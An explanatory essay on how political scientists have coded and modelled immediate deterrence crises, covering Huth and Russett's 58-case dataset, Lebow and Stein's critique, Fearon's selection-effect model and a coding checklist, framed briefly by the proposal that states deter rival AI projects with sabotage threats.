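# What makes deterrent threats succeed in international crises, and what this implies for threats against AI projects

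## What an immediate deterrence crisis is and how it is studied

An immediate deterrence crisis is a confrontation in which one state, the challenger, threatens to attack and another, the defender, answers that it will fight if the attack comes. In the crises that political scientists have studied most closely, the defender acts on behalf of a weaker state or a territory, called the protégé. The practical question is when the defender's answer prevents the attack. Statistical work on this question goes back at least to Bruce Russett's 1963 article "The Calculus of Deterrence", and much of the later debate concerns a single collection of 58 crises.

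This literature became relevant to AI in 2025, when a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) suggested that states could deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Such a threat raises the same question as earlier crises, which is whether a government that has already started something will stop because a rival threatens to use force. Those crises provide some of the only systematic evidence on this, though how well they fit the AI case is a separate question.

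### The sequence of a crisis

*Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon 1994) breaks a crisis into four decisions. First, the challenger decides whether to threaten the defender. If it does, the defender decides whether to answer with its own threat, such as a mobilization or a public declaration that it will resist. After seeing the defender's answer, the challenger decides whether to act on its threat. If it acts, the defender chooses between fighting and backing down. Real crises involve more messages and channels, and often more than two governments, but most empirical work uses some version of these four steps.

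Mobley's *Gauging the Iraqi Threat to Kuwait in the 1960s* uses declassified British papers to reconstruct one such crisis, over Kuwait in the summer of 1961. Under an 1899 treaty, Britain had run Kuwait's foreign relations and by implication protected it. In June 1961 an exchange of letters replaced that arrangement with an explicit promise of British military help if Kuwait's ruling family asked for it. The challenge came when Iraq's leader, Abd al-Karim Qasim, responded by publicly committing to make Kuwait part of Iraq, and British diplomats in Baghdad began to report that tanks and infantry were moving south toward the port of Basra. Britain made its counterthreat in the first days of July by landing troops in Kuwait. Iraq did not invade, so Britain never had to make the fourth decision, and Arab League troops later took over from the British.

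Fearon lists the case as a success for deterrence, with Iraq as challenger, Kuwait as protégé and Britain as defender, but that label is open to doubt. In March 1961 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had judged the Iraqi army capable of little more than internal security. Mobley reports that after the landing, British reconnaissance aircraft flew along the border in heavy haze and never found the tanks, and that by mid-August the committee would say only that reports of their movement were unconfirmed. Qasim may have planned to invade and changed his mind, or he may never have planned to invade. Because of doubts like these, researchers have long disputed which crises belong in the data.

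### The basic terms

*Deterrence*, by Lebow and Stein (1990), two critics of the statistical work, defines deterrence as an attempt to prevent an action by convincing whoever is considering it that they would lose more than they would gain. The defender has to say what behavior it will not accept, publicly commit to punishing or restraining anyone who engages in it, show that it has the resolve to do so, and have the means.

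Patrick Morgan introduced the distinction between general and immediate deterrence in 1977. General deterrence applies to an adversary that has not yet made a threat. It rests on the existing power relationship between the two states and holds as long as the adversary does not seriously consider a challenge. Immediate deterrence begins once a challenge is under way and aims to stop the challenger from carrying it out. In 1961, general deterrence failed when Qasim laid claim to Kuwait, and immediate deterrence (if one accepts the label) succeeded when no Iraqi troops crossed the border. The data sets consist of immediate crises because these involve a threat and a counterthreat that historians can record, while successful general deterrence produces no event.

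Extended deterrence protects a third party, as Britain protected Kuwait, while direct deterrence protects the defender's own territory. Both differ from compellence, in which a state uses a threat to make another stop or undo something it is already doing. Lebow and Stein cite Austria-Hungary, which in 1913 compelled Serbia to end its occupation of northern Albania. Deterrence and compellence can be hard to tell apart in practice, because the challenger has often begun to act by the time a crisis is under way.

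A threat's credibility is how likely the challenger thinks the defender is to carry it out, and the challenger can be wrong. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, notes that until Britain declared war on August 4, 1914, German leaders still saw some chance that it would stay out. Britain's warnings were therefore only partly credible, even though it was about to fight.

### The classical claim

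The standard theory treats the challenger as weighing a gamble. Huth and Russett (1984), in *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, write it as an expected-utility condition. Let *p* be the challenger's estimate of the probability that the defender will resist. Let *W* be the value to the challenger of attacking and meeting resistance, *G* the value of attacking and meeting none, and *S* the value of leaving things as they are. The challenger attacks if

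*p* × *W* + (1 − *p*) × *G* > *S*

Suppose an unopposed conquest is worth 10 to the challenger, a war is worth −20, and the existing situation is worth 0. Then attacking is worthwhile only if the challenger puts the chance of resistance below one in three. The defender can try to raise its credibility, which means pushing the challenger's estimate above that threshold. It can also lower the threshold. If better defenses make the war worth −40, a one-in-five chance of resistance is enough to deter the challenger. One in five is also enough if the war stays at −20 and a concession raises the value of the existing situation from 0 to 4.

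The defender makes a similar calculation earlier. It commits before it knows whether the threat will work, so it has to estimate the chance that the challenger will attack anyway. Huth and Russett concede that few if any leaders put firm numbers on any of this, but their argument requires only that leaders reason roughly in terms of more and less.

The inequality implies that, across a set of crises, more credible threats should fail less often, and the early statistical studies set out to test this prediction. Fearon objects that the classical theory covers only the last two of the four decisions. The challenger has usually considered the defender's likely response before making its first threat, and this selection effect can reverse the prediction among the crises that occur.

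### The 58 crises

Huth and Russett's 1984 study used 54 cases from 1900 to 1980. They found these cases by searching lists of wars and disputes, published case studies, and the indexes of newspapers and news digests. A crisis qualified only if the challenger made an overt threat and the defender then made an overt counterthreat. This rule excludes North Korea's 1950 invasion of the South, because the United States had made no overt deterrent threat beforehand, and Argentina's invasion of the Falklands, because Britain had made none.

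By 1988 the two had revised the collection to 58 extended immediate deterrence crises between 1885 and 1983, the version most later researchers have reanalyzed. They coded 34 of the 58 as successes, a little under 60 percent. In the other 24, the challenger attacked, and there is also a record of whether the defender then fought.

The 58 cases range from the Berlin blockade of 1948 to two Guatemalan challenges to Britain over Belize in the 1970s, and each counts as one case. Twenty-four date from after the Second World War, and the defender had nuclear weapons in 15 of those. By Fearon's count, 20 of the 58 involve a minor-power challenger and a major-power defender, and in 40 the two sides had already faced each other in an earlier crisis. "Challenger" and "defender" describe roles in the sequence, not who was in the right. In one case from the autumn of 1950, in which deterrence failed,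 the challenger was the United States, advancing into North Korea, and the defender was China.

Researchers have tried to explain the outcomes of these crises with four groups of factors: the military balance, the interests at stake, reputations, and signaling and bargaining behavior (Huth 1999, *Deterrence and International Conflict*, a review of the field).

| Group | Main indicators | When the challenger can know them |
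|---|---|---|
| Military balance | Ratio of the defender's and protégé's forces to the challenger's, at the point of conflict (immediate), after some months of mobilization (short-term) and in a long war (long-term); the defender's nuclear weapons | Before the first threat, except for the immediate balance |
| Interests at stake | Alliance, trade, arms supplies and closeness on the map between defender and protégé | Before the first threat |
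| Past record | Whether the defender gave way, bullied its opponent or reached a stalemate in its last crisis | Before the first threat |
| Bargaining in the current crisis | Whether the defender matches the challenger's military preparations (tit-for-tat); whether it refuses the main demand but offers compromise (firm-but-flexible) | Only during the crisis |

Fearon added the last column. He calls facts known before the first threat *ex ante* indicators and facts that emerge afterward *ex post* indicators, and argues that the two kinds can have opposite effects on whether a threat works.

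Each group affects a term in the inequality. A strong defending army makes war worse for the challenger. An alliance or a record of standing firm should raise the challenger's estimate of the chance that the defender will resist. Bargaining behavior is harder to assign to a term. Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, treat tit-for-tat and firm-but-flexible behavior as raising the value of leaving things alone, because they let the challenger back down without losing face.

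### Reading a logit coefficient

The outcome in these data is a yes or a no, and the analyst wants a probability. A logit model gets there in two steps. It first adds up a score: a constant, plus each factor multiplied by its own coefficient. It then converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−score))

A score of 0 gives 50 percent, a score of 1 gives 73 percent, and a score of 2 gives 88 percent. Negative scores mirror these, so −2 gives 12 percent. Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the observed successes and failures as probable as possible. *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (Huth 1988) applies a probit model to the 58 cases. A probit is fitted the same way but uses a slightly different curve to turn scores into probabilities. Its coefficients run on a smaller scale, so their sizes are not directly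 comparable with those from a logit.

A coefficient's sign shows whether success is more common (positive) or less common (negative) when the factor is present or larger, with the other factors in the equation held fixed. Its size is harder to interpret, because the coefficient adds a fixed amount to the score, and the effect on the probability depends on the starting score.

One of Fearon's equations has five factors, including whether the defender adopts a tit-for-tat bargaining policy. The coefficient for tit-for-tat is 1.56, which means it multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a little under five. How much this changes the chance of success depends on the starting point. When two states have met in a crisis before, have equal forces at the point of conflict, and are not a minor power against a major one, the equation gives deterrence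 an 11 percent chance of success if the defender adopts neither of the two bargaining policies, and 37 percent with tit-for-tat. When a minor power challenges a major power it has never faced in a crisis, again with equal local forces, tit-for-tat raises the chance from 89 percent to only about 98 percent.

The standard error measures how far an estimate might be off by chance. Researchers conventionally call a coefficient statistically significant when it is at least about twice its standard error, because an estimate that large would turn up less than one time in twenty if the factor had no effect. The coefficient for tit-for-tat, with a standard error of 0.77, just passes, but its 95 percent range runs from almost no effect to a twentyfold increase in the odds. Estimates from 58 crises can't be much more precise than this, so the direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their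 size.

A variable can fail the test of statistical significance and still matter. In another of Fearon's equations, the defender's possession of nuclear weapons has a coefficient of 1.36, nearly as large as the one for tit-for-tat, with a standard error of 1.00. If nuclear weapons made no difference, an estimate at least that far from zero would appear a little less than one time in five. The earlier analysis had dropped the variable as insignificant. Fearon points out that only 15 of the 58 defenders had nuclear weapons, so the data held too little information to settle whether they made a difference.

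Signorino and Tarar make a more basic criticism of the method. In an ordinary logit or probit equation of this kind, a factor always pushes the probability in one direction. They argue that this doesn't suit a strategic interaction, where the challenger's choice depends on what it expects the defender to do and the same factor can influence both governments. Increasing a factor may then make war more likely up to a point and less likely beyond it. They build both sides' decisions into their statistical model, which correctly classifies the challenger's choice in over 96 percent of the cases. But the model uses 21 coefficients to fit 58 crises, and a model that flexible will fit its original cases fairly well whether or not it could predict a new one.

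## Deciding which crises count and whether the threat worked

The doubt about whether Qasim ever meant to invade Kuwait can arise in any crisis where the challenger holds back. *Dancing in the Dark* (2023), a report from HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, compares the problem to the Sherlock Holmes story in which the crucial clue is a dog that did not bark. It is easy to see that nothing happened but much harder to explain why.

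An analyst has to decide which crises count and what counts as success before calculating a success rate, and these decisions greatly affect the result. Huth and Russett found a success rate of almost 60 percent, while Lebow and Stein, working from mostly the same crises, found two successes in ten.

### Huth and Russett's rules

Morgan had proposed counting a threat as successful only if the challenger's leaders held back mainly because of the threat of retaliation. Huth and Russett left this test out of their 1984 study because, they wrote, nobody can make that judgment definitively. They added that they were satisfied the threat was largely the reason in every case that met their other criteria, but their critics were not convinced.

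Huth and Russett relied on rules about behavior instead. According to Fearon, their rule for challengers is that at least one of the leaders who shape policy has to be recommending or considering force, and this has to show in the state's actions or official statements. To apply it to the Soviet challenge to Turkey in 1946, for example, they used British intelligence reports of Soviet military movements that March, as they explain in *Testing Deterrence Theory* (1990). They consider it irrelevant what Turkish or American officials thought the Soviets intended, since only Soviet behavior can show whether there was a Soviet threat.

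For a crisis to count, the defender's counterthreat has to involve military force and come before the fighting has gone far. Huth and Russett set the limit at 200 to 250 deaths. They treat later threats as compellence, and they dropped some of their original cases for this reason.

The same threshold helps define the outcome. Deterrence fails if the challenger attacks and deaths pass that number, or if the defender makes major concessions under threat of force. The 24 failures therefore include at least one crisis without an attack, Munich in 1938. Some of the successes did involve fighting. In 1970 Syria had already intervened militarily in Jordan when Israel threatened to respond, and Huth and Russett count the case as a success because deaths stayed below the threshold.

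Applying these rules requires some judgment about intent. Huth and Russett first included Italy's 1935 challenge to Ethiopia, with Britain as defender, because they took British naval measures in the Mediterranean to be partly a deterrent bluff. They later dropped the case because they decided the measures were a precaution against an Italian attack on the British fleet, which left only one verbal warning to count as a deterrent threat. They also deleted cases when new evidence indicated that the challenger had never intended to attack. However, they require much less proof of intent than their critics do.

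### Lebow and Stein's re-reading

Lebow and Stein researched the cases from scratch, had students code them independently, and met with the students to resolve differences. Under their definition, which is close to Morgan's, deterrence succeeds only if the challenger considered an attack, or another action the defender had forbidden, and decided against it because the defender convinced it that the consequences would be unacceptable.

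Lebow and Stein disagree with Huth and Russett about what counts as evidence of intent. Governments move troops for many reasons, so Lebow and Stein want to establish intent from documents and the wider historical context. Most of the cases fail that standard. In their reading, Germany never seriously considered attacking France over Morocco in 1911, Japan had no immediate plans to invade Mongolia in 1936, and Qasim's threat to Kuwait in 1961 was probably a bluff.

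Fearon's figures for Lebow and Stein's review don't add up. He reports that they examined 67 cases from the 1984 and 1988 collections and kept 10, which would leave 57 discarded, but he gives the number discarded as 53 in one passage, 41 in another and 43 in a third. Part of the explanation is that Lebow and Stein set several cases aside because the evidence was too thin to code, which is different from finding that no deterrence took place. According to their notes, they also coded three compound crises twice, which turned the 54 cases of 1984 into 57, and they assessed only 51 of the final 58 cases because they had started on the earlier version of the data.

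The outcomes are easier to establish. Lebow and Stein first reported eight failures and three successes among the ten cases because they had counted Munich as both. They later recoded it as only a failure, leaving two successes. One was a 1964 American warning to Turkey not to invade Cyprus. The other was an Egyptian attempt in May 1967 to deter Israel from attacking Syria, which they concede worked only partly or briefly.

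Lebow and Stein also accused Huth and Russett of confusing deterrence with compellence, and named eight crises in which they thought the defender was practicing compellence. Seven of these are in the final collection of 58, and Huth and Russett had coded six of the seven as successes. Removing all seven would only lower the success rate from 59 percent to 55 percent. The much larger fall, to two in ten, comes mainly from the demand for proof of serious intent.

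| Crisis | Coding by Huth and Russett | Coding by Lebow and Stein |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey against Greece, Britain defending, 1922 | Success | Compellence, which failed |
| Germany against Czechoslovakia, 1938 (Munich) | Failure | At first one failure and one partial success, later a single failure |
| Soviet Union against Turkey, United States defending, 1946 | Success | Not a deterrence encounter |
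| Iraq against Kuwait, Britain defending, 1961 | Success | Not a deterrence encounter |
| Israel against Syria, Egypt defending, 1967 | Failure | Brief success in May |
| Syria against Jordan, Israel defending, 1970 | Success | Compellence, which succeeded |

The two pairs of researchers recorded opposite outcomes for the 1922 crisis, and both may be right. Lebow and Stein count it as a failure because Britain failed to make Turkish forces withdraw from Chanak, on the Dardanelles. Huth and Russett answer that the British were also trying to deter an attack, and they count that effort as a success. HCSS argues that states often pursue deterrence and compellence together, so anyone who applies a single standard of success will misjudge what happened.

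### The reply

Huth and Russett accept that establishing intent is important, but they object to how Lebow and Stein did it. They argue that researchers can use judgments about intent as data only if they write down rules that don't depend on the known outcome and apply them consistently, which Lebow and Stein had not done. A historian who knows that the attack never came can easily conclude that the challenger wasn't serious, and a government that backed down has good reason to say it never planned to attack. Huth and Russett also quote an earlier book by Lebow, which advises a researcher faced with conflicting interpretations to "adopt what appears to him the most convincing interpretation."

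Huth and Russett also doubt that the documents are enough to establish what challengers intended. Lebow and Stein describe the challenger's intentions as uncertain in only one case, Indonesia's threat to seize West Irian from the Netherlands in 1961 and 1962. The chief of staff of Indonesia's armed forces had warned that an invasion could not take place before the middle of 1962, and a political settlement came before any invasion. But no documents on the challenger's intentions are available for a number of other crises, and Huth and Russett ask how Lebow and Stein can be so sure about those.

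Another objection is that Lebow and Stein admit a case only if the defender demonstrated its resolve. Researchers want to know whether showing resolve makes threats more effective, and they can't learn this from data that exclude every defender who looked irresolute. The requirement that challengers be serious suits Lebow and Stein's own interest in whether strongly motivated leaders misjudge risks, but it also excludes the challengers who were easiest to dissuade. Fearon later built an explanation of the whole dispute on that observation.

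Huth and Russett reject both of the remaining successes. The American warning of 1964 was a threat to suspend economic aid, and their definition requires a military threat. Egypt's success in 1967 lasted about a week before Israel attacked, which they consider too short to count. If they are right on both points, Lebow and Stein have no successes left. Fearon remarks that even one robust success in about 90 years of crises would be among the strongest regularities in international politics, comparable to the finding that democracies almost never fight each other. A result that extreme is a reason to check carefully how the cases were chosen.

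On the 1964 warning, though, Fearon notes that deterrence theory is about the cost the target expects, whether military or economic. Huth and Russett restricted their cases to military threats, which was a reasonable way to save effort but isn't part of the theory. An analyst studying only threats of force should leave the case out, but one studying coercion more broadly has no obvious reason to.

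Huth and Russett have the stronger argument about procedure, but their rules probably include some crises in which there was no attack to deter. Turkey in 1946 may be one. Lebow and Stein cite historians who say that Soviet pressure there was purely diplomatic and that the Turks saw it that way. The figure of almost 60 percent is therefore best read as the share of crises in which the challenger neither attacked on a large scale nor won major concessions. The share in which a threat prevented an attack must be lower, though nobody knows by how much.

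Accepting the critics' codings would not refute deterrence theory either. *Practicing Coercion*, a later reanalysis, applies Boolean logic to both sets of codings to test which conditions are necessary or sufficient for a threat to work. It finds that Lebow and Stein's data, analyzed this way, support the theory's core hypotheses more strongly than Huth and Russett's do.

### What the threat was supposed to prevent

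The argument about intent depends on what would have happened without the threat. On a strict reading of the classical theory, a threat succeeds only if the challenger would otherwise have attacked. Fearon argues that this is too narrow, because an attack would hurt the challenger too, and it may hope to get what it wants through concessions. If a protégé would have given up territory without a defender, a threat that prevented this accomplished something, even if the challenger would not have invaded. Britain's landing in Kuwait might count as a success on these grounds even if Qasim was bluffing.

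A dispute over a trivial concession is hardly a crisis, but Fearon points out that the classical theory has no threshold for how large the concession must be, so each pair of researchers chose its own. Lebow and Stein set theirs high, sometimes accepting only an immediate attack, and Huth and Russett set theirs lower.

Researchers can also disagree because they have different actions in mind. *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974), the standard set of case studies, by Alexander George and Richard Smoke, counts the Berlin blockade of 1948 as a failure of American deterrence. Huth and Russett counted it as a success. The two pairs could agree on all the facts, because Huth and Russett asked only whether the defender deterred the use of military force, which a blockade does not require.

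### Compromise as a third outcome

Many crises end with each side getting part of what it wanted, but a coder with only two categories has to record each one as a success or a failure of deterrence. Vesna Danilovic's *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* (2001) adds compromise as a midpoint. It also sets stricter criteria for deciding that a defender issued an immediate deterrent threat, and applies both changes to a new collection of crises from 1895 to 1985.

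The extra category changed the apparent role of military power. Of the three outcomes, only compromise was strongly associated with the balance of power. In studies with two outcomes, the measured effect of power on "success" therefore depends partly on how the researcher classified compromises, which may account for some of the disagreement between studies. Danilovic's later work, *When the Stakes are High*, puts more weight on a major power's regional interests, which it argues limit how much other factors can matter.

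The tighter test helps less in judging whether the challenger intended to attack. It gives more assurance that the defender made a threat, but a defender can clearly threaten a challenger who was never going to attack.

Signorino and Tarar also use three outcomes: the existing situation survived, the defender capitulated, or the two sides went to war. Unlike the simple count of 24 failures, this separates defenders who gave way from those who fought, but it has no separate category for compromise.

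### One crisis under every rule

The Munich crisis shows how much depends on these choices. In 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia, and threatened to take it by force. Britain and France had made commitments on behalf of Czechoslovakia in May. In September they signaled hesitantly that an attack would mean war, then agreed to let Germany have the territory.

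The case easily meets Huth and Russett's rule for challengers, since Hitler's threat was overt. It also meets Lebow and Stein's stricter test, because Hitler did want to attack. But the two pairs of scholars disagree about whether Britain counts as a defender, so identifying the parties can be as contentious as judging their motives.

Huth and Russett code the outcome as a failure because Britain and France made major concessions under the threat of force. Lebow and Stein at first saw two encounters in the crisis and called one a partial success, since the prospect of war had helped dissuade Hitler from attacking. In the end they coded the crisis as a single failure. Fearon notes that they didn't explain the change and that their account of events stayed the same. Both pairs agree that the outcome was mixed but a failure overall.

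If coders can choose among three outcomes, compromise seems the natural label, because Hitler gave up the attack and received the territory. A strict coder could still call the case a failure, because the territory was his main demand. Coders must also use judgment to separate compromise from success and from failure. Under Signorino and Tarar's scheme, which builds on Huth and Russett's codings, the case would have to be a capitulation, even though no attack came first.

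Whether a threat counts as a success also depends on how long the analyst follows the case. At the end of 1938, an analyst could say that the threat of war had at least prevented an invasion. But Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939, so an analyst who follows the case for six months will find little success.

Fearon says that threats deterred an imminent attack while concessions bought it off. That is probably the most accurate account, but no single code can express it.

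### A checklist for coding a crisis

1. Write down which action the defender wants to prevent before looking at how the crisis ended. Invasion, blockade and a demand for territory need separate entries, because a threat can stop one and fail to stop another.

2. Grade the evidence of intent, and keep the weak cases in the data. A documented decision or plan to attack is the strongest evidence, followed by troop movements that fit an attack, and then by words alone. Define the grades in advance, and report the success rate both with and without the weakest group. If the two rates are far apart, the result depends on how one treats possible bluffs.

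3. Find the defender's counterthreat, date it, and note who made it and whether it threatened force or something else. Leave out the question of how resolute the defender seemed, since that belongs among the factors to test.

4. Fix the time window at both ends. Huth and Russett's limit of 200 to 250 deaths is one way to decide when it is too late for a threat to count as deterrence. For the other end, they say only that a week is too short. Six months or a year would be defensible, as long as the analyst uses the same period for every crisis.

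5. Record what each side gave up, and code compromise separately. If the method allows only two outcomes, run the analysis twice, counting compromises as successes the first time and as failures the second.

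## Allowing for the way states choose their crises

Even carefully coded crises are not a fair sample. A crisis enters the data only if a challenger makes a threat and a defender answers it, and both governments decide whether to act partly by guessing how things will end. An alliance or a strong army that researchers use to explain the outcome may therefore also have influenced whether the crisis happened. This distortion is called a selection effect. Fearon modeled it in the early 1990s and reached the surprising conclusion that, among the crises that occur, the most credible threats should fail most often.

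### The moves and the payoffs

The model attaches payoffs to the four decisions described earlier, with "mobilizing" standing for any serious counterthreat. Each government has its own values for the issue in dispute (*a*), for war (*w*) and for the loss it suffers if it backs down after a show of force (*r*). Fearon calls this loss an audience cost because leaders who threaten and then retreat face criticism at home, from voters or from colleagues in a politburo. Mobilizing shifts the prospects in a war in the defender's favor by an amount *m*. The existing situation is worth zero to both sides.

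| Outcome | Challenger gets | Defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Defender doesn't mobilize and gives way | *a* | −*a* |
| Defender doesn't mobilize, challenger backs down anyway | a small loss | a small gain |
| Defender mobilizes, challenger backs down | −*r* | *r* |
| Defender mobilizes, challenger acts, defender gives way | *a* + *r* | −*a* − *r* |
| War without mobilization | *w* | *w* |
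| War after mobilization | *w* − *m* | *w* + *m* |

Each government knows its own value for war but only the range that the other's falls in. Suppose the issue is worth 10 to the defender, and the challenger thinks the defender's value for war could be anything from −40 to 0. A defender at −10 or above would rather fight than concede, so the challenger initially believes there is a one-in-four chance that it faces such a defender. Most of the model's predictions depend on this initial belief.

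### What each side learns

Counterthreats can work only because challengers are unsure whether the defender will resist. If governments knew each other's values, a challenger that expected resistance would make a threat only if it was willing to fight, so every counterthreat would fail.

Under uncertainty, what governments do depends on how much they are willing to risk. The most determined challengers threaten and then act. Others stay quiet or try a probe, threatening and then retreating if the defender resists. Determined defenders mobilize and fight, while less determined ones concede at once or bluff. A challenger that sees the defender mobilize should raise its estimate of the chance of war, because a bluffing defender risks incurring *r*. If the defender doesn't mobilize, the challenger acts and meets no resistance. Fearon compares a crisis to a filter because less motivated governments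 are more likely to drop out at each step.

The filter works only if leaders suffer for backing down. Otherwise timid leaders would act the same as determined ones, and nobody could tell them apart. In the autumn of 1990, outsiders found it hard to judge whether Saddam Hussein would fight, partly because they couldn't tell whether bluffing would hurt him at home. The leader of a small state may even win applause for standing up to a large one and then backing down.

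### Why the more credible defender fails more often

Consider a challenger that plans to retreat if the defender mobilizes. It gains *a* if the defender does nothing and loses *r* if the defender responds. If *x* is the chance that the defender will mobilize, probing is worthwhile only when

(1 − *x*) × *a* > *x* × *r*, or *x* < *a* / (*a* + *r*)

If the prize is worth 10 and retreating means losing 5, a challenger can expect to gain from probing as long as the chance of mobilization is below two thirds. A defender that is willing to fight will always mobilize, since this improves its position in a war and may make the challenger retreat. So if the challenger thinks the defender is more than two-thirds likely to be willing to fight, it won't probe. The only states that still issue a challenge are those that will go ahead even after the defender mobilizes, so the counterthreat always fails.

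A simplified example shows what happens in a less extreme case. Suppose there are 100 potential challengers, whose gains from an unopposed attack, *g*, run from 1 to 100. Each would lose 40 in a war. A challenger that puts the chance of resistance at *p* proceeds if (1 − *p*) × *g* exceeds 40 × *p*. It applies this rule when deciding whether to threaten, and again after the counterthreat has raised *p*.

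If the challengers doubt that the defender will fight, and *p* is 0.2, the 90 of the 100 with gains above 10 make a threat. The counterthreat surprises them and raises *p* to 0.6. Only gains above 60 now justify going on, so 50 of the 90 retreat. If the challengers instead expect a fight from the start, and *p* is 0.6, only the 40 with gains above 60 make a threat. They have already allowed for resistance, so the counterthreat raises *p* only to 0.65, and 14 of them retreat.

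| | Challengers doubt the defender will fight | Challengers expect the defender to fight |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of resistance before the crisis | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Never make a threat | 10 | 60 |
| Make a threat | 90 | 40 |
| Average gain among those who threaten | 55.5 | 80.5 |
| Chance of resistance after the counterthreat | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Retreat | 50 | 14 |
| Attack | 40 | 26 |
| Success rate of the counterthreat | 56% | 35% |

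The defender that challengers take more seriously has the lower success rate, but it also suffers fewer attacks, 26 rather than 40. Most of its deterrence happens before any crisis begins and so never enters the data. Credibility still helps once a crisis is under way. If the counterthreat to the 90 challengers had raised *p* to 0.65 instead of 0.6, 64 of them would have retreated instead of 50. Fearon likewise argues that greater credibility helps in any given crisis but is associated with failure across crises, because it is also associated with more determined challengers.

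The example leaves out the option to retreat and the harm a challenger would suffer by retreating. Each challenger decides whether to threaten as if it would have to follow through. If challengers could retreat without harm, all 100 would threaten in both situations, and there would be no selection.

The result also depends on the small rise from 0.6 to 0.65. If the counterthreat raised *p* to 0.68, 25 of the 40 (63 percent) would retreat, and the reversal would disappear. Fearon defends the small rise by arguing that challengers have already taken the defender's credibility into account when they make the threat, so it has no further effect when the counterthreat comes. He doesn't have to assume this separately in his full model, where the chance that a challenger acts despite a counterthreat stays level or rises as the defender's expected willingness to fight increases.

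### Three hypotheses

Fearon draws three predictions from the model. They depend on whether an indicator is *ex ante* (known before the first threat) or *ex post*.

The example leads to a hypothesis about interests. If the defender visibly cares about the protégé before the crisis, fewer states should issue a challenge, but counterthreats against those that do should fail more often. Evidence of the defender's interest that emerges during the crisis can't have influenced which states issued a challenge, so it should make a counterthreat more likely to succeed. The classical theory predicts that both kinds of evidence make success more likely.

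Military power is more complicated because it has two opposing effects. A strong defender is more likely to fight over any given issue, which by the same logic should leave only determined challengers. But few challengers will threaten something a strong state obviously cares about. They tend to pick issues that may not matter much to it, so they learn more from a firm response. Fearon expects this second effect to be stronger. He hypothesizes that the more the balance of forces favors the defender beforehand, the more often its counterthreats will succeed. Strength that becomes visible during the crisis should also help.

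The classical theory also predicts that strong defenders succeed more often, so finding that they do cannot show which theory is right. Fearon defends his own version by arguing that the classical explanation requires weak challengers to overlook the defender's superiority until the defender responds. However, he formally derives the choice-of-issue argument only for a case in which the defender's value for war is uncertain and the challenger's is known. He leaves the case where both sides' values are uncertain to later work.

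The last hypothesis is that counterthreats work less often between states that have already faced each other in a crisis. An earlier crisis shows that both governments were willing to run risks over some issue. This holds even if the defender eventually gave way, because a defender unwilling to fight would probably not have resisted at all. A challenger that returns therefore expects more resistance than it would from a state it had never faced. However, the model covers only a single crisis, and governments that expect to meet again might behave differently the first time. Fearon acknowledges that the prediction should be checked against a repeated version of the game.

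### Why Lebow and Stein found more failures

If we kept only the credible threats in the example, as Lebow and Stein did with their cases, we would discard most of the 90 challenges to the doubtful defender and keep the 40 challenges to the defender that everybody expected to fight. The success rate would fall even if every government had reasoned correctly. Lebow and Stein took their low success rate, two in ten, as evidence that psychological biases lead strongly motivated leaders to ignore threats. Fearon answers that his model of rational governments predicts this kind of result.

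Their demand for proof of serious intent has a similar effect. According to Fearon, a challenger normally considers attacking only after learning that it can't get enough through concessions. By the time it draws up war plans, it has already met some resistance and decided to continue. A researcher who requires such plans as evidence will therefore mostly find challengers that no threat was likely to stop. The researcher will miss challengers that dropped their demands before making war plans, even though a threat may be why they did so.

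This is one explanation for the gap between the two success rates, and it doesn't require deciding who coded the crises correctly. But if Lebow and Stein judged challengers unserious partly because they knew that no attack had followed, as Huth and Russett suspected, that would also have removed successes. Ten cases are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Germany in 1903 and 1914

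To illustrate selection, Fearon compares two crises in which Germany was a challenger. Early in the twentieth century, Germany used gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts and compensate German nationals. It did not expect American resistance. In November 1902 the US secretary of state had told Britain and Germany that his government regretted the use of force but would not oppose it as long as nobody took territory. President Theodore Roosevelt then concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean and issued veiled warnings. Germany agreed to arbitration, although historians still argue over whether Roosevelt delivered an ultimatum, and few would say that he was clearly ready for war with Germany.

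In July 1914 Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia knowing that Russia might fight. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told his assistant early that month that a local war and a continental war were about equally likely, which implies even odds of Russian intervention. He considered British intervention possible but less likely. When reports of Russian military preparations began arriving on July 26, he concluded that Russia would probably fight, and he tried to make Russia look like the aggressor. The Russian threat failed even though it was much more credible than Roosevelt's had been.

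The British warning that reached Berlin on the night of July 29 was less convincing than Russia's preparations, but it had more effect. Bethmann twice cabled Vienna to urge restraint. By then Austria-Hungary was too committed to reverse course, and he soon gave up. Fearon believes an earlier and firmer British warning might have worked, even if the Germans had continued to doubt it.

These comparisons fit the theory well, but the British part is open to dispute. The historian Marc Trachtenberg attributes Bethmann's brief change of course mainly to news of Russia's partial mobilization. If he is right, Germany hesitated mainly because of a threat it had expected. Fearon takes the more conventional view and calls the cases supportive rather than decisive.

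### Whether challengers read the indicators correctly

The argument assumes that challengers know the *ex ante* indicators and judge them roughly correctly. An alliance can't discourage weakly motivated challengers if they overlook it or expect the defender to break it. If they learn how important it is only during the crisis, it works like new information and should make the counterthreat more likely to succeed.

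Fearon tests this with four measures of the defender's interest in the protégé. He first checks whether each measure predicts that the defender fought in the 24 crises where deterrence failed, and then how it relates to success across all 58 crises. If challengers read a measure correctly, its sign should reverse between the two tests. For example, a measure that predicts fighting in the first test should predict failure in the second. The sign reverses for alliances, geographic closeness and arms supplies, but not for trade.

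Three reversals out of four is modest support, since at least three would reverse about 31 percent of the time if the signs were random. None of the four simple correlations with success is statistically significant. With 58 cases, a correlation would have to be about 0.26 to be significant, and the largest is 0.17. The results for alliances and arms supplies become significant once Fearon adds the other factors, but that equation fits nine factors to only 58 crises.

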